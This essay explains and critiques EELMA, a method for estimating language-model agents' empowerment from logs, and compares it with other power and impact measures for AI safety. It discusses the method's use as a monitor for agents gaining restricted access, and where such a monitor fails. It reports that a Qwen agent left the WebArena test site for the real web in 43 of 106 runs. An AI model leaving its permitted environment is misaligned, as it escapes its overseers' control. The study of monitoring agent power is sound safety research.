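Language-model agents act through text, so logs of their work contain web pages, commands and replies that rarely repeat word for word. Song and colleagues built EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), the first method for estimating effective empowerment from such logs. It grew out of a research project in the winter of 2024–25, and they presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. According to the project's web page, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, the researchers worried that agents might start to seek power while nobody could measure how much they had. They also wanted a cheaper alternative to benchmarks, which need people to design the tasks and can miss abilities that nobody thought to test.

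### How EELMA works

EELMA learns from triples taken from recorded runs. Each triple contains the text the agent saw at some moment, the action it took, and the text it saw at a random later moment. EELMA doesn't require information about the agent's goal or whether the agent succeeded.

A pretrained embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "The agent is in column 2, row 1" and "Row 1, column 2 is where the agent stands" should therefore get similar lists, whereas exact text matching would treat them as two different states. A small network then shortens each list to 32 numbers. It is trained together with the rest of the estimator, so it tends to keep information that helps predict later text.

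EELMA then learns two scores with InfoNCE, the multiple-choice method described above. The score f(s,a,s⁺) says how well a later text s⁺ fits the current text s and the action a together. The score g(s,s⁺) says how well it fits the current text alone. The estimate is

E ≈ average of [f(s,a,s⁺) − g(s,s⁺)]

If training goes perfectly, f is log [p(s⁺|s,a)/p(s⁺)] plus a constant, and g is log [p(s⁺|s)/p(s⁺)] plus another constant. Subtracting g from f removes p(s⁺) and leaves log [p(s⁺|s,a)/p(s⁺|s)], up to a constant. The average of this log ratio is the mutual information between the action and the later state, given the current state. Without the subtraction, the agent would also get credit for what is predictable from the current page alone. For example, an agent browsing a shop's website will probably still be on that website a minute later, whatever it clicks.

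### Why some estimates are negative

Some of EELMA's estimates are negative, although mutual information never is. Song and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and limited samples. They also describe the estimate as a lower bound, but it can be too high or too low because it is the difference between two lower bounds given by InfoNCE.

Suppose the current page and the action together carry 3 bits of information about a later page, and the current page alone carries 2.5 bits. The action then adds 0.5 bits. If the two quantities are underestimated as 2.9 and 2.1 bits, the difference is 0.8 bits, which is too high. If they are underestimated as 2.4 and 2.45 bits, the difference is −0.05 bits, which is too low. For this reason, *Predicting Declension Class from Form and Meaning* (2020), a linguistics paper that uses a similar subtraction, gives up the claim that its result is a lower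 bound.

InfoNCE only compares candidates with one another, so adding a constant to every candidate's score doesn't affect training. But EELMA averages the raw scores, so these constants add a further error to its estimate unless the constants for f and g happen to be equal. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. EELMA's numbers are probably more useful for comparing agents or actions than for measuring influence in bits.

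### Gridworld and Tower of Hanoi

The researchers first tried EELMA on two games small enough that they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, by counting how often each action led to each later state. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini had to reach a random cell on a 5-by-5 grid. In the three layouts, fixed boxes walled the agent in, fixed boxes left it a way out, or boxes it could push walled it in. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to rearrange four disks on three rods without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, a rule that allows only 81 arrangements.

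Across states, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the direct calculation. The estimates were lowest for the agent behind fixed boxes, higher when it had a way out and higher still when it could push the boxes. Legal moves also scored well above illegal ones, which left the game unchanged. The averages were less accurate than the rankings. In Gridworld, EELMA's average was 0.149 bits, above the directly calculated 0.134, even though EELMA is supposed to give a lower bound. In Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's average was 0.223 bits, compared with 0.295 from the direct calculation.

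To test how paraphrasing affects the results, Song and colleagues had a small language model reword every observation. In Gridworld, the average from the direct calculation fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits, while EELMA's average barely changed, at 0.155 bits. In Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's average fell to 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the true value. The rewording may be partly responsible, since one version described a stack of disks numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1 as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

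The paper's main text nevertheless describes EELMA as robust to this kind of variation in both games. It reports a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits for the reworded Tower of Hanoi, lower than the 0.158 bits for the original wording. The 0.127 figure is hard to reconcile with an average underestimate of 0.27 bits, because the root-mean-square error over the same states would then have to be at least 0.27 bits.

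In another check, Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated empowerment from a definition and some statistics about each state. Its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. But the prompt specified a score from 0 to 10 instead of a number of bits, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a language model could estimate empowerment.

### Reasoning, memory and model choice

In the same games, the researchers changed one part of the agent at a time. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three responses raised the Tower of Hanoi estimate from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored higher than cheaper models such as GPT-4o-mini. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference for Gemma 3 or Llama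 3.2. Agents with higher estimates generally earned more reward.

None of these changes affected the agent's empowerment in the original sense, because the rules of the game and the available moves stayed the same.

Song and colleagues also made the games harder by increasing the number of boxes from four to seven or disks from three to five, and used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate the maximum influence available. The gap between the agents' effective empowerment and this maximum widened as the games grew. This comparison separates the influence the environment permits from the influence the agent exerts, but it was possible only because the games were small.

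### WebArena

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working websites modelled on real ones. Song and colleagues used four of its domains: GitLab (a site for sharing code), Reddit (a forum), Shopping (an online shop) and Shopping Admin (the shop's management pages). They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. They compared each agent's estimated empowerment with its discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the more steps it takes.

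Estimated effective empowerment was strongly correlated with discounted reward in GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin (0.83 to 0.94), but there was no clear relationship in Shopping. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39. With so few points, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in seven. The correlation with reward was weaker for simpler measures, at 0.16 for how evenly an agent spread its visits across states and −0.04 for the share of states it reached.

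Each high correlation is based on only four models. The table shows the success rate and the estimate in bits for the three OpenAI models.

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1% / 0.42 | 14.4% / 0.51 | 12.2% / 0.38 |
| Reddit | 4.7% / 0.42 | 14.2% / 0.71 | 17.1% / 0.39 |
| Shopping Admin | 9.3% / 0.36 | 14.8% / 0.46 | 17.0% / 0.36 |
| Shopping | 15.5% / 0.50 | 12.8% / 0.69 | 15.0% / 0.55 |

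GPT-4o has the highest empowerment estimate in every domain, but o3 completed more tasks in Reddit and Shopping Admin. The agreement between empowerment and reward depends partly on discounting the reward, because o3 usually needed more steps. Even with the discount, the agreement in Reddit comes mostly from GPT-4o, since o3 earned about twice as much discounted reward as GPT-4o-mini but had a slightly lower empowerment estimate.

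The researchers explain the Shopping result by suggesting that reasoning, not navigation, limited the agents. For example, an agent asked to find the price range of a Canon photo printer can open every relevant page and still get the range wrong. This is plausible, since the estimates for Shopping were already fairly high. Another explanation is that the three OpenAI models completed 29, 24 and 28 of the 187 tasks, so there was little difference in performance to predict.

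Qwen did badly at the Reddit tasks, yet its empowerment estimate was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. This result has a clearer cause. In 43 of its 106 runs, Qwen left the test site for the outside web, most often for the real Reddit, and each outside page raised its estimate because it was a new state reached through the model's own action. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", but they also suggest that the model had confused the test copy of Reddit with the real site.

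The Qwen case also shows what EELMA counts as influence on the web. The definition refers to the state of the environment, but the recordings contain only the page in front of the agent. Opening a page and deleting a customer's order both change the recorded text, so an agent that could only follow links and read would still get a positive score. *Scaling Empowered Agents* warns that an agent can become highly empowered by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". In a survival game similar to Minecraft, it addressed this by counting only changes to what the agent was carrying. An assessor of web agents could similarly record the website's database instead of the page.

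### Customer service and the value of doing nothing

The researchers also tried EELMA on τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers by calling tools that look up and change records. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the airline domain, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. Ranking the models by discounted reward gave the same order, though with only three models this would happen by chance one time in six.

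In the retail domain, the ranking reversed. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls, and the system returned many different error messages. Each error could be predicted from the call that caused it, so the mutual information was high even though no customer's order had changed. The same problem arises when an agent's failed calls all appear in its own transcript, and the remedy is the same. τ-bench already checks its database to decide whether an agent has succeeded, so using the database as the outcome variable would remove the credit for error messages.

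Song and colleagues see the retail result as a limit of the method, because the estimate stops tracking capability when every model is close to the lowest possible performance. The models passed 3% to 7% of retail tasks and 28% to 34% of airline tasks, but the airline scores are not safely above that floor either. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, so all three Qwen models did worse in the airline domain than an agent with no influence. Some airline customers ask for things that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that never touches the database passes those tasks automatically.

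Much better models have the same trouble with these tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 airline tasks with one general-purpose set-up. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, GPT-5 30% and o3 20%. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that an agent could score well on the airline tasks and still fail with real customers, who may push it harder to break the rules. Agreement with the airline scores is weak support for EELMA, because it isn't clear what those scores measure.

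### Influence or competence?

Even if the correlations with reward were all strong, they would mainly be evidence about competence. In WebArena, every model had the same browser, websites and permissions, so differences between their scores had to come from how they behaved. Measuring how much influence a set of tools gives an agent requires a test in which the tools vary and the model stays the same.

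The Gridworld layouts are a tiny test of this kind. The model was the same in all three, and its score rose when it had more room to move and boxes to push. I expect a similar test on the web would be easy to run. Researchers could give one model read-only access to a website, then permission to edit, then administrator rights, and check whether the estimate rises each time.

There is also a theoretical argument for linking empowerment with reward, which Song and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Vivek Myers and colleagues:

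√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is a measure of average reward over many goals, β is how strongly the agent favours actions with higher expected reward, and e is Euler's number. A high E would guarantee a high J. The result assumes that goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, that the agent can reach every state and that it looks very far ahead. J also includes a bonus for choosing actions at random. People rarely want an agent to pursue goals picked evenly from all possible states of a website, and they don't usually value randomness for its own sake, so the inequality gives little assurance about performance on ordinary tasks.

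Csaky gives a simple case of an agent that has influence but no competence. The agent controls m switches that set an irrelevant variable, and it never observes the thing it is supposed to find out. It therefore has m bits of empowerment and no information about its target. An agent that wanders through outside websites is a less clear-cut case. Its high score is an error as a measure of capability, but at least partly right for someone worried about what an agent might get into, because the agent did go where it was not supposed to go.

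### The login test

In the experiment closest to a safety use, agents had to log in themselves. WebArena normally logs them in automatically, but Song and colleagues switched this off for the shop's management pages, so an agent first had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini logged in on none of its 182 runs, and GPT-4o without memory on none of its 20.

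Song and colleagues then looked at the scores of individual typing actions. Valid usernames and passwords averaged 0.268 bits per run and invalid ones averaged −0.094 bits, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that effective empowerment could help detect an agent gaining access to restricted systems, without anyone having to list the dangerous actions beforehand. They go further in their summary for general readers, writing that the method automatically highlights moments of unexpected access.

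The result is encouraging, but it does not yet show that empowerment can work as an alarm. The comparison covered only login attempts that the researchers had already identified, so it does not measure how many ordinary clicks would score as high. There may be many, since GPT-4o's average over all its actions in the standard version of the same domain was 0.46 bits, well above the average for a successful login. That figure comes from separate runs, and the unknown constants may differ, but it gives no reason to think logins would stand out. The access was also not really unexpected, since the standard prompt specifies which page has the passwords.

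The breakdown by type of action is odd as well. When the researchers averaged over individual actions instead of runs, valid usernames scored 0.448 bits and valid passwords only 0.210, although a username alone doesn't give access. Invalid usernames scored 0.170, almost as much as valid passwords, but there were only 22 of them, so that figure could easily be inaccurate.

A deeper problem is that a single action scores highly when it leads somewhere unusual for that agent, regardless of how much the agent can do there. In exact form, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of what follows this action and the distribution of what usually follows from the same state. Suppose an agent types the right password on three out of four visits to a login page and the wrong one on the fourth, and the two never lead to the same later pages. The right password then scores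 log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.42 bits, and the wrong one scores log₂ (1/0.25) = 2 bits. If the agent typed the right password every time, the score would be zero.

A monitor built on this score would therefore detect departures from an agent's habits better than it would detect power. That could still be useful, since an agent that suddenly logs in to a system it has never used before deserves attention, but the monitor would miss an agent that did this routinely. To find actions that open up new options, a monitor could compare the effective empowerment of the states before and after each action. This would still miss options that the agent has but never uses.

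The method also has to learn from examples. Song and colleagues found that their estimates stabilized with about half of their data, and that training EELMA added about 5% to the resources needed to collect the WebArena runs. These requirements are modest for an evaluation with hundreds of similar runs. The method doesn't help much the first time an agent does something new, because the estimator has to extrapolate from examples of other things.

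### Newer agents

The agents in these experiments are far behind those of late 2026. The three OpenAI models completed between 5% and 17% of their WebArena tasks. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models for operating computers, reports a score of 73.9% on WebArena-Verified, a later version of the benchmark. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer test of web agents, GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 62.3% of tasks.

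Nobody appears to have published EELMA results for agents like these. Later work applies empowerment to other problems. *Scaling Empowered Agents* mentions EELMA but studies simulated robots and game characters. *Learning to Choose* (2026) uses empowerment in a looser sense to help a team of language-model agents select methods of analysis, favouring choices that give consistent, interpretable results. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* is about the influence of the person the agent assists.

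A newer agent's score is hard to predict. A more capable agent wastes fewer actions on errors and dead ends, which should raise its empowerment estimate, but it may also act more predictably, which would lower the estimate. In τ-bench, the more capable models already made fewer distinct tool calls. If the effect of predictability is larger among strong agents, EELMA's scores could start to fall as agents improve.

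The data to find out would not be hard to collect. NorthCUA's developers already run at least five attempts at each candidate training task, all from the same starting point and each in an isolated copy of the environment. EELMA requires repeated attempts from one starting point to compare the results of different actions. The environments also record the files and application settings that an agent leaves behind, so researchers could use these as the outcome variable instead of counting every page the agent opens.

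## Does more empowerment mean more power to bring about what matters?

Suppose one agent controls twenty battery-powered lamps and can turn each on or off. It can produce 2²⁰ patterns, about a million, so its empowerment is 20 bits. Another agent has a single reliable switch for a city's electricity. It can produce two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit, although most people would worry far more about a mistake with the switch than with the lamps.

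Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give a similar example, a button that cuts the power to a million houses. They conclude that empowerment measures the precision of an agent's control more than its total impact. The button would give 1 bit even if an assessor recorded separately whether each house had power, because all the houses would lose power together. An agent with separate switches for twenty districts would have 20 bits, the same as the agent with the lamps.

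### Value, scale and permanence

Empowerment depends only on how likely each outcome is after each action, not on how much the outcome matters. If the outcome "lamp seven is on" were replaced by "the hospital has no power", with the same probabilities, the agent's empowerment in bits would not change.

The size of a change doesn't affect empowerment either. A heater that can set a room to 20 or 21 degrees gives 1 bit of empowerment, and so does one that can set it to 20 or 60. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair et al., 2019) proposes a replacement for mutual information that grows with the distance between outcomes, but somebody has to choose how to measure that distance. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) describes METRA, a skill-learning method that uses the time needed to get from one state to another. That measure would not help with the city's electricity, because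 on and off are one step apart, while opposite patterns of the lamps are twenty steps apart if the agent changes one lamp at a time.

The ability to cause a permanent effect can add very little to an agent's empowerment. If an agent controls a dial with 16 settings, adding a button that destroys the dial gives it 17 possible outcomes instead of 16, which raises its empowerment over one step from 4 bits to 4.09. Pressing the button permanently reduces its empowerment over the dial to zero. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore leave the button alone, but an assessor who looked only at the starting value would see almost no difference between an agent with the button and one without it.

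Comparing empowerment before and after an action would reveal the destroyed dial, but it would miss a loss offset by an equal gain. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi. The agent takes the sushi off and puts a vase on, and the vase breaks. The agent can no longer reach outcomes with an intact vase, but it can now reach outcomes with the sushi, so its empowerment could be the same as before.

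Less empowerment is not always safer. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalised for having empowerment might smash a vase to get rid of the option of smashing it later. Less empowerment is not always worse either, because people sometimes want to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) mentions a couple who have a child and then have fewer choices of where to go on holiday.

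### Influence without attainment

An agent can have a lot of influence and still be unable to achieve any of its goals. Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig prove this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Their examples involve a person whose controls depend on a robot assistant, but the calculations would be the same for an AI agent whose tools depend on its permissions.

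They compare empowerment with a form of attainment-based power from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. It starts from a list of possible goals, each of which is a set of states that someone might want the world to be in. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the agent would reach it if it tried, reduced a little for delay. Attainment-based power is then

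I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all the goals. An agent that can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give 0 bits.

To connect the two measures, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use "goal revelation", the mutual information between the agent's goal and the path that the world takes. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They prove that

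floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information here is calculated for the agent's actual behaviour, so it cannot exceed the maximum over all possible behaviours. Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information because the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. If the agent usually succeeds, an observer can guess its goal by checking which goal came true. For N equally likely goals, no two of which can come true together, and an average success rate of c, the floor is

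B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

where h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. This version leaves out the discount for delay and sets ζ to 1, and the floor is zero if c is no higher than 1/N. For the lamp with the loose wire, the goals are "lit" and "dark" and the agent succeeds 90% of the time. The floor is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and the other three quantities are also 0.531 bits.

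Attainment-based power can exceed empowerment, but the floor cannot. For the same lamp, attainment-based power is log₂ (0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, which is more than the lamp's empowerment. The floor rises with attainment-based power, so a high success rate guarantees a minimum amount of empowerment. But high empowerment does not guarantee a high success rate, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with a board of toggle switches.

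A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one particular room. There is also a board with seven toggle switches that have nothing to do with any goal. The person has three steps, and a robot decides whether the doors or the toggles work.

- If the toggles work, the person can flip one of seven or wait at each step. That gives 8³ = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits of empowerment, and no way into any room.
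- If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That gives 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits, and every goal is attainable.

A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore lock every door. The difference grows without limit as the number of toggles or steps increases. The toggles still give more empowerment if we count only final states instead of whole paths, with 64 outcomes (6 bits) compared with five (2.32 bits) for the doors.

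Goal revelation would get this case right, because it is zero with the toggles and 2 bits with the doors. It fails when somebody scrambles the controls. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and a working interface delivers the chosen one 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same failure for either goal. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the two controls without telling the person, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal from the result. But the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero.

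Empowerment is also the same before and after the swap. Whether that is a fault depends on what the assessor wants to know. An AI agent that noticed the swap could press the other button and succeed 90% of the time, so its potential influence is unchanged. Attainment-based power better describes what the agent would achieve before it noticed the swap.

The floor above doesn't apply when goals overlap, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another that an assessor could estimate from logs. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing (which the researchers call "efficacy", in a different sense from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's) with how often the result would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. If these rates are 80% and 20%, the floor is 0.8 log₂ (0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits. The assessor has to know what each person was trying to do and check which rate is higher,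 because if there are ten goals and people always miss their own while satisfying two others, the floor is still 0.32 bits.

### POWER

A different approach is to ask how much reward an agent could earn if someone gave it a goal at random. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity called POWER in this way and use it to study when optimal agents tend to keep their options open. For an agent in state s,

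POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could expect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can move to any of k states in one step and stay there has a POWER of k/(k + 1), the average of the highest of k random rewards.

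The lamps and the city switch show how much the measures depend on the choice of goals. The table gives each measure twice, once counting every state of the world as a possible goal or outcome, and once counting only the city's electricity. The values leave out the discount in attainment-based power and apply to an agent that can set all its lamps in one step.

| | Lamps, every state | Switch, every state | Lamps, electricity only | Switch, electricity only |
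|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 20 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Attainment-based power | 20 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER | 0.999999 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

When every state is included, empowerment, POWER and attainment-based power all rank the lamps above the switch. POWER and attainment-based power rank the switch higher only after someone decides that electricity matters and lamp patterns don't, and the same decision makes empowerment rank the switch higher too.

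POWER depends on how likely each reward function is, so a list of goals is not enough to calculate it. Turner, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that even a dead end can have the highest possible POWER if the rewards favour it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) calls this kind of assumption about rewards the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking. It argues that a measure of power should track how much someone can change the outcome, not how good the available outcomes already are. Empowerment does better by this standard, since an agent with no influence always has 0 bits.

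Turner, Smith and colleagues prefer POWER partly because empowerment can miss control over later choices. Suppose an agent chooses between black and white, then between red and blue. In one world its first choice fixes the second, and in another it can choose both freely. In both worlds it has two possible states at each step, so its empowerment over the state at any one time is 1 bit. Measuring empowerment over the whole path instead gives 1 bit in the first world and 2 bits in the second, so the problem is with the single-time version of empowerment. The researchers themselves suggest a similar change.

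Both measures have more trouble accounting for what the agent knows. We wouldn't say that someone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, even though some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner, Smith and colleagues therefore also define POWER using the best policy that the agent knows. In their example, five end states are possible, but reaching two of them requires finding one exact action among an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6.

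Heitzig and Potham account for people's limited ability by modeling how they behave when they have a particular goal. This doesn't require knowing anyone's actual goal, but the list of possible goals has to cover every state of the world, and the model has to be reasonably accurate. They also calculate the best number of options to offer someone who makes more mistakes when the menu is longer. If the person follows a standard model of noisy choice with a rationality of 3, and ζ is 2, the best number is about 19. Attainment-based power is 2.4 bits with that many options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. Empowerment instead rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits, because it counts every option the person could pick. An AI agent with hundreds of similar tools might have the same problem.

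### Measures of impact

Some researchers measure the effect of each action instead of an agent's power. They compare the world after an action with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This makes it easier to account for how permanent an effect is.

The simplest version asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that breaking one vase then counts as much as breaking a hundred, because either makes a return impossible. Their alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

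d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here b is the baseline state, s is the current state, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The sum covers every state x. Gains don't cancel losses, so this measure would count the loss of the vase that the agent swapped for the sushi.

The score does not rise in proportion to the damage, however. Suppose the world consists of ten vases that the agent can break but not mend, and that delay doesn't matter. There are 1,024 states, and breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, so the score is 0.5. Breaking two scores 0.75, and breaking all ten scores 0.999. Over a long enough horizon, empowerment starts at 10 bits and falls by 1 bit for each broken vase, which seems a more natural scale.

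*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses reward functions instead of states. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how much reward the agent could earn on a set of other goals. It penalises increases as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost anything. The other goals can be random, and in small grid worlds five random reward functions were enough to prevent most of the side effects tested, probably because the same damage interferes with many different goals.

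*Conservative Agency* also criticises empowerment as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". This is partly right, since changing what counts as one action can raise empowerment, though adding a second button that does the same thing as the first doesn't. An agent that can set all twenty lamps with one command has 20 bits of empowerment over one step. If it can change only one lamp per step, it has log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits.

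Impact measures need a sensible definition of doing nothing, and there isn't always one. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

These measures don't identify what matters, either. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest that human feedback could provide better weights. If the measure ignores delay and the agent can turn the city's electricity back on, cutting it scores zero. The score would be higher only if the model included the lasting harm people suffered during the blackout.

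### Recording only what people care about

The best argument for empowerment is that it doesn't require a list of goals, which is hard to write correctly. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen list could lead to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot trained to maximise attainment-based power could manipulate the choice of goals.

Myers and colleagues' inequality relating effective empowerment to average reward gives some theoretical support for leaving goals out of the measure. But the inequality assumes evenly spread goals and reachable states. The board of toggles violates both assumptions, because people care only about the rooms and can't enter them while the toggles work.

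A natural fix is to restrict the outcome variable to things that people care about. If the assessor records only which room the person ends up in, the toggles give 0 bits and the working doors give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The same restriction would remove the credit that web agents get for actions unrelated to their task. The assessor also has less to decide than with POWER. They have to decide whether the city's electricity matters, but not whether anyone wants it on or off, or how likely each preference is.

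The repair does not account for scale, because a switch for one house and a switch for a whole city each give 1 bit of empowerment over the electricity they control. It accounts only partly for permanence. Measuring the outcome a year later would leave out effects that fade by themselves, but a setting that anyone could reverse would still count the same as a destroyed archive if nobody had changed the setting back by then.

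When actions are unreliable, more empowerment can also mean less success, even if every outcome is a goal. The lamp with the loose wire responds correctly 90% of the time, whether it is being switched on or off. Suppose another lamp always turns off on command but turns on only 75% of the time. Someone who wants light as often as dark succeeds 90% of the time with the loose wire and 87.5% with the other lamp, yet the other lamp gives more empowerment, 0.558 bits compared with 0.531. If the other lamp is lit, the switch must have been up, and that certainty raises the mutual information more than it helps the person.

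A simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggests that such disagreements are common. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The simulation therefore tests empowerment after the repair, with no irrelevant toggles or scrambled controls. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation averaged 0.497 and the floor averaged 0.274.

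Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip somewhat understates the agreement. The state with the most goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Empowerment agreed less with attainment-based power, and the two gave the same order for about 79% of random pairs of states in the same environment. Restricted empowerment could therefore be a reasonable way to find the states where an agent can achieve the most, but it would often get close comparisons wrong.

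The assessor also has to include every outcome that matters. Listing too many outcomes can let trivial ones, such as lamp patterns, outweigh important ones, such as whether a city has electricity, but the measure ignores anything left off the list. For example, if an assessor recorded only the balances in a trading agent's accounts, the measure would not count the agent's ability to email its clients' details to a stranger.

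## What happens when the environment contains other agents and people?

In most of the examples so far, the agent was alone in its environment. When others are present, their behaviour becomes part of the channel. If everyone acts at once and b stands for what the others do, the channel from the agent's actions to the outcome is

p(s|a) = Σ p(b) p(s|a,b)

where the sum covers everything the others might do. An agent's empowerment therefore depends on other agents' policies.

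*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) includes a case that works like a staircase lamp with a switch at the top and another at the bottom, where flipping either switch reverses the lamp. Someone at the bottom has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if the top switch stays where it is. If somebody at the top sets that switch by tossing a coin, the person at the bottom still has 1 bit when they can see the top switch before acting, but none when they can't, as with the lamp whose wiring was reversed on random days.

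*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses the same averaging for a person who shares an environment with a robot, so changing the robot's policy can change the person's empowerment. An AI agent's empowerment could also change while the agent stays the same, for example if the staff who handle its requests start refusing some.

### Unpredictable neighbours

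The linear-Gaussian method originally assumed the same amount of noise in every state, so it could not represent a neighbour who adds noise only when nearby. Salge, Glackin and Polani removed this restriction in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013) by estimating the noise separately for each starting position.

One simulation had two discs, each 30 centimetres across, on a flat surface. At each of four steps, the first disc could turn by up to 45 degrees before accelerating forwards. The outcome variable was its final position and velocity. The second disc turned at random, moved in a straight line or stayed fixed. In the last two cases, the first disc's model correctly predicted what the second would do.

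Where the discs could not meet, the first disc's empowerment was the same whether the second disc was fixed, moved in a straight line or moved at random. Where a collision was possible but avoidable, empowerment fell substantially if the second disc moved at random, much less if it moved in a straight line and only slightly if it was fixed. Most of the loss therefore came from the second disc's unpredictability. Collisions could even increase empowerment, because overlapping discs pushed each other apart and the first disc could partly control the direction of the extra speed.

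The researchers then let the first disc move towards the states with the highest empowerment. It hit the disc that moved in a straight line on most runs, but hit the disc that moved randomly on only three, although nobody had told it to avoid collisions. This result depends on the physics of the simulation. An agent that maximised empowerment would avoid every collision if collisions could break its motors.

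Salge and colleagues point out that an agent's empowerment near a neighbour depends on how well the agent's own model predicts that neighbour, even if the neighbour's behaviour is completely regular. An agent might therefore lose empowerment at first by staying near an unfamiliar neighbour, then regain it by learning the neighbour's habits. An AI agent that gets better at predicting its users could gain influence in the same way, without any new tools.

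### Groups of agents that maximise empowerment

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, April 2026) extended the linear-Gaussian method to groups in which every agent maximises empowerment. It treats an agent's own actions as the signal and other agents' actions as noise. For example, a motor with three times the variance of the vibration had 1 bit of empowerment over a slider. If a second motor adds movement with twice the variance of the vibration, the total noise variance triples and the first motor's empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + 3/3) = 0.5 bits.

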